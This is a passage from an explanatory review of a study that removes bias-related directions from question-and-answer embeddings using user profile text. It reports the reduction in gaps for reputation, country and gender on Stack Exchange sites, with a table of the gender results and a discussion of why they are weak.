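where x is the vector of the question and answer. They then remove the 50 directions of x that covary most strongly with the profiles. A binary gender label can supply only one such direction. A profile supplies many, and they may relate to country, education or seniority as well as gender, so one run can reduce several biases.

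This worked well for reputation, the score that users earn on the site. On the mathematics site, the gap between users with high and low reputation in how often the classifier recognized a helpful answer fell from 11.8 points to 1.7, and to 1.8 with SAL and the actual labels. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, the gap between countries fell from 11.5 to 2.0 with profiles and 3.4 with labels. For gender, the results were much weaker. These are the gaps in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama and Mistral:

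| Site | No erasure | Random directions | Gender labels | Profile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

Shao and colleagues' explanation, that there was little gender bias to remove, holds for Stack Overflow and mathematics but not for Super User, where the original gender gap was larger than the gap for any other attribute. On Super User, removing random directions worked almost as well as using the profiles, and using the gender labels changed nothing.

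These gaps more likely have causes other than gender information in the vectors. If women and men answer different kinds of questions, a classifier can be less accurate for one group even if the text contains no trace of the writer's gender. The gender labels are also rough, because Shao and colleagues inferred them by matching display names with baby names recorded in England and Wales since 1996. In the gender experiments, the classifier predicted helpfulness with only 54% to 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so some of the gaps may be noise.
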